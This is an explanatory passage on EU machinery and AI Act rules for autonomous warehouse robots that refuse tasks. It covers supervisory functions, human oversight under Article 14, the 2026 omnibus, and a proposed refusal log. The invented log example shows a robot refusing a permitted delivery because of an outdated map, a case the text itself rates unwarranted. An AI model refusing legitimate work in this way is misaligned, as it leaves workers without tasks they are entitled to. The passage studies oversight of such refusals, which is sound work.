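For mobile machines that work autonomously, the regulation introduces, where relevant, a *supervisory function*. This is a remote link through which a supervisor receives information and may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. CEN, a European standards body, lists the function among the additions to the old directive. The supervisor must be able to see the area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices must be working. The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself, even when following a remote order.

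These rules on remote supervision leave little room for overriding a safety refusal. A supervisor at a screen could stop the warehouse robot or send it somewhere safe, but could not use the remote link to make it ignore its protective devices. Orders may also reach the robot in other ways, however. A company's scheduling software can still assign it a pallet to deliver, and the rules leave open whether someone may insist on the delivery.

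Manufacturers must also prevent unauthorised use of the controls where necessary, and remote-controlled machinery may respond only to the intended control units. Such machinery must stop automatically and immediately if it receives a stop signal, if the driver loses control, or if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, whether or not stopping suits the task.

### Human oversight, and what the 2026 omnibus changed

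Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

A supervisor can disregard a robot's refusal without making the robot do the task, for example by deciding that the refusal is wrong and sending a forklift. So even if a refusal counts as output, Article 14 need not conflict with the table, under which nobody may override a refusal that protects bystanders. Article 14 also gives the people assigned to oversight the power to override, which is much closer to Slavkovik and colleagues' proof of authority than to letting whoever is nearby insist.

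However, Article 14 will no longer apply directly to most warehouse robots. The AI Act originally covered AI in machinery through Section A of its Annex I, which lists product laws that apply alongside the Act's own requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight.

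| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as managing workers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in products still in Section A, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

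The high-risk rules for AI in products were originally due in August 2027, and the omnibus delays them by up to a year. A hospital robot that counts as a medical device stays in Section A, so Article 14 can still apply to it directly.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls this concerning, because AI now does work that mechanical safeguards used to do, and workers can be hurt or killed if it fails. The omnibus does require the new rules to offer a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. How well they do so for refusals will depend on their wording, such as whether they keep the right to disregard an output or mention only the stop button.

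The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. Software performs a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is solely for convenience, user assistance or efficiency. A program that refuses dangerous loads would probably qualify, but one that only gives the message "I'm busy until 14:10" probably wouldn't. A manufacturer can't avoid the rules simply by calling the first program a convenience, because the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people.

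### Does any rule require a reason?

Neither the robot standard nor the Machinery Regulation nor Article 14 specifically requires a robot to say why it has refused a task. The closest requirement is in section 1.1.6 of the Machinery Regulation's Annex III, which Certifico's *Essential Health and Safety Requirements* reproduces. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour that operates with some autonomy must be able to tell operators about its planned actions, such as "what it is going to do and why". OSHwiki describes the new requirements for such machines as an extension of the ergonomics rules.

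A robot that says "I'm taking this drum to bay 7, because bay 4 is next to the chargers" would both satisfy that wording and explain its refusal. A robot that stays where it is may not have a planned action to explain. The duty also applies only to machines with self-evolving behaviour, so a robot with fixed rules, like the Nao on the desk, might not have to explain anything.

The supervisory function could indirectly give the supervisor a reason for a refusal. It must alert her to dangerous situations that require her to step in, so a robot that refuses to enter an aisle because a shelf is collapsing may have to report the shelf. The robot wouldn't have to give that reason to the worker in the aisle who gave the order. A company that wants robots to explain refusals to the people around them will have to ask for that feature when it buys the robots.

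### What a refusal log should record

A log lets people review a refusal afterwards. Some recording is already compulsory or due to become so. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines to record data on their safety software's decisions and keep it for a year so that authorities can check compliance. The Commission also has to carry the AI Act's rules on automatic logs over into machinery law. Neither set of rules is designed for refusals, and a robot that declines a task because it is busy may not have to record anything.

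This invented entry shows what a useful log could contain. The robot has declined to take solvent to a bay that its map places beside the battery chargers.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The order, as heard and as understood | "Take the drum to bay 4"; solvent, to bay 4 |
| Who gave it, and how the robot knew | A loader, from his badge |
| The check that failed, and the evidence | Safety; the map of 3 June shows chargers 2 metres from the bay |
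| What stopped the robot | The command checker, before any movement |
| What the robot said | "I can carry this drum, but not to that bay, because it's next to the chargers" |
| What people did next | The supervisor reported that the chargers had moved |
| How it ended | Fact corrected, no override; drum delivered at 14:32 |
| Later review | Refusal unwarranted; the map was out of date |

The cause and the spoken reason need separate entries, because a log that kept only the sentence would hide any mismatch between them.

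The log should also record corrections separately from overrides. Here the supervisor corrected the robot by supplying a fact that removed its objection. If the chargers had still been there and she had insisted, that would have been an override, and the log would need to record what the robot told her about the danger, what authority she had, and whether anyone else was at risk. Repeated corrections suggest that the robot's map is wrong. Updating the map won't help with repeated overrides, which mean that people think a rule is wrong or that somebody is under pressure to ignore it.

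The log should list protective stops separately, because counting them as refusals would make the robot seem to refuse orders far more often than it does. The log should also include at least a sample of the orders that the robot obeyed. A reviewer who sees only refusals can find the unwarranted ones but not the hazards that the robot missed.

Such a log is also a record of workers' mistakes. If a loader expects a reprimand each time the robot refuses his order, he may stop asking the robot about doubtful loads and move them by hand. The company could record roles instead of names for ordinary refusals and keep names for overrides, where somebody has accepted responsibility. If the company uses an AI system to judge workers by the logged refusals, that system may be high-risk under the AI Act.
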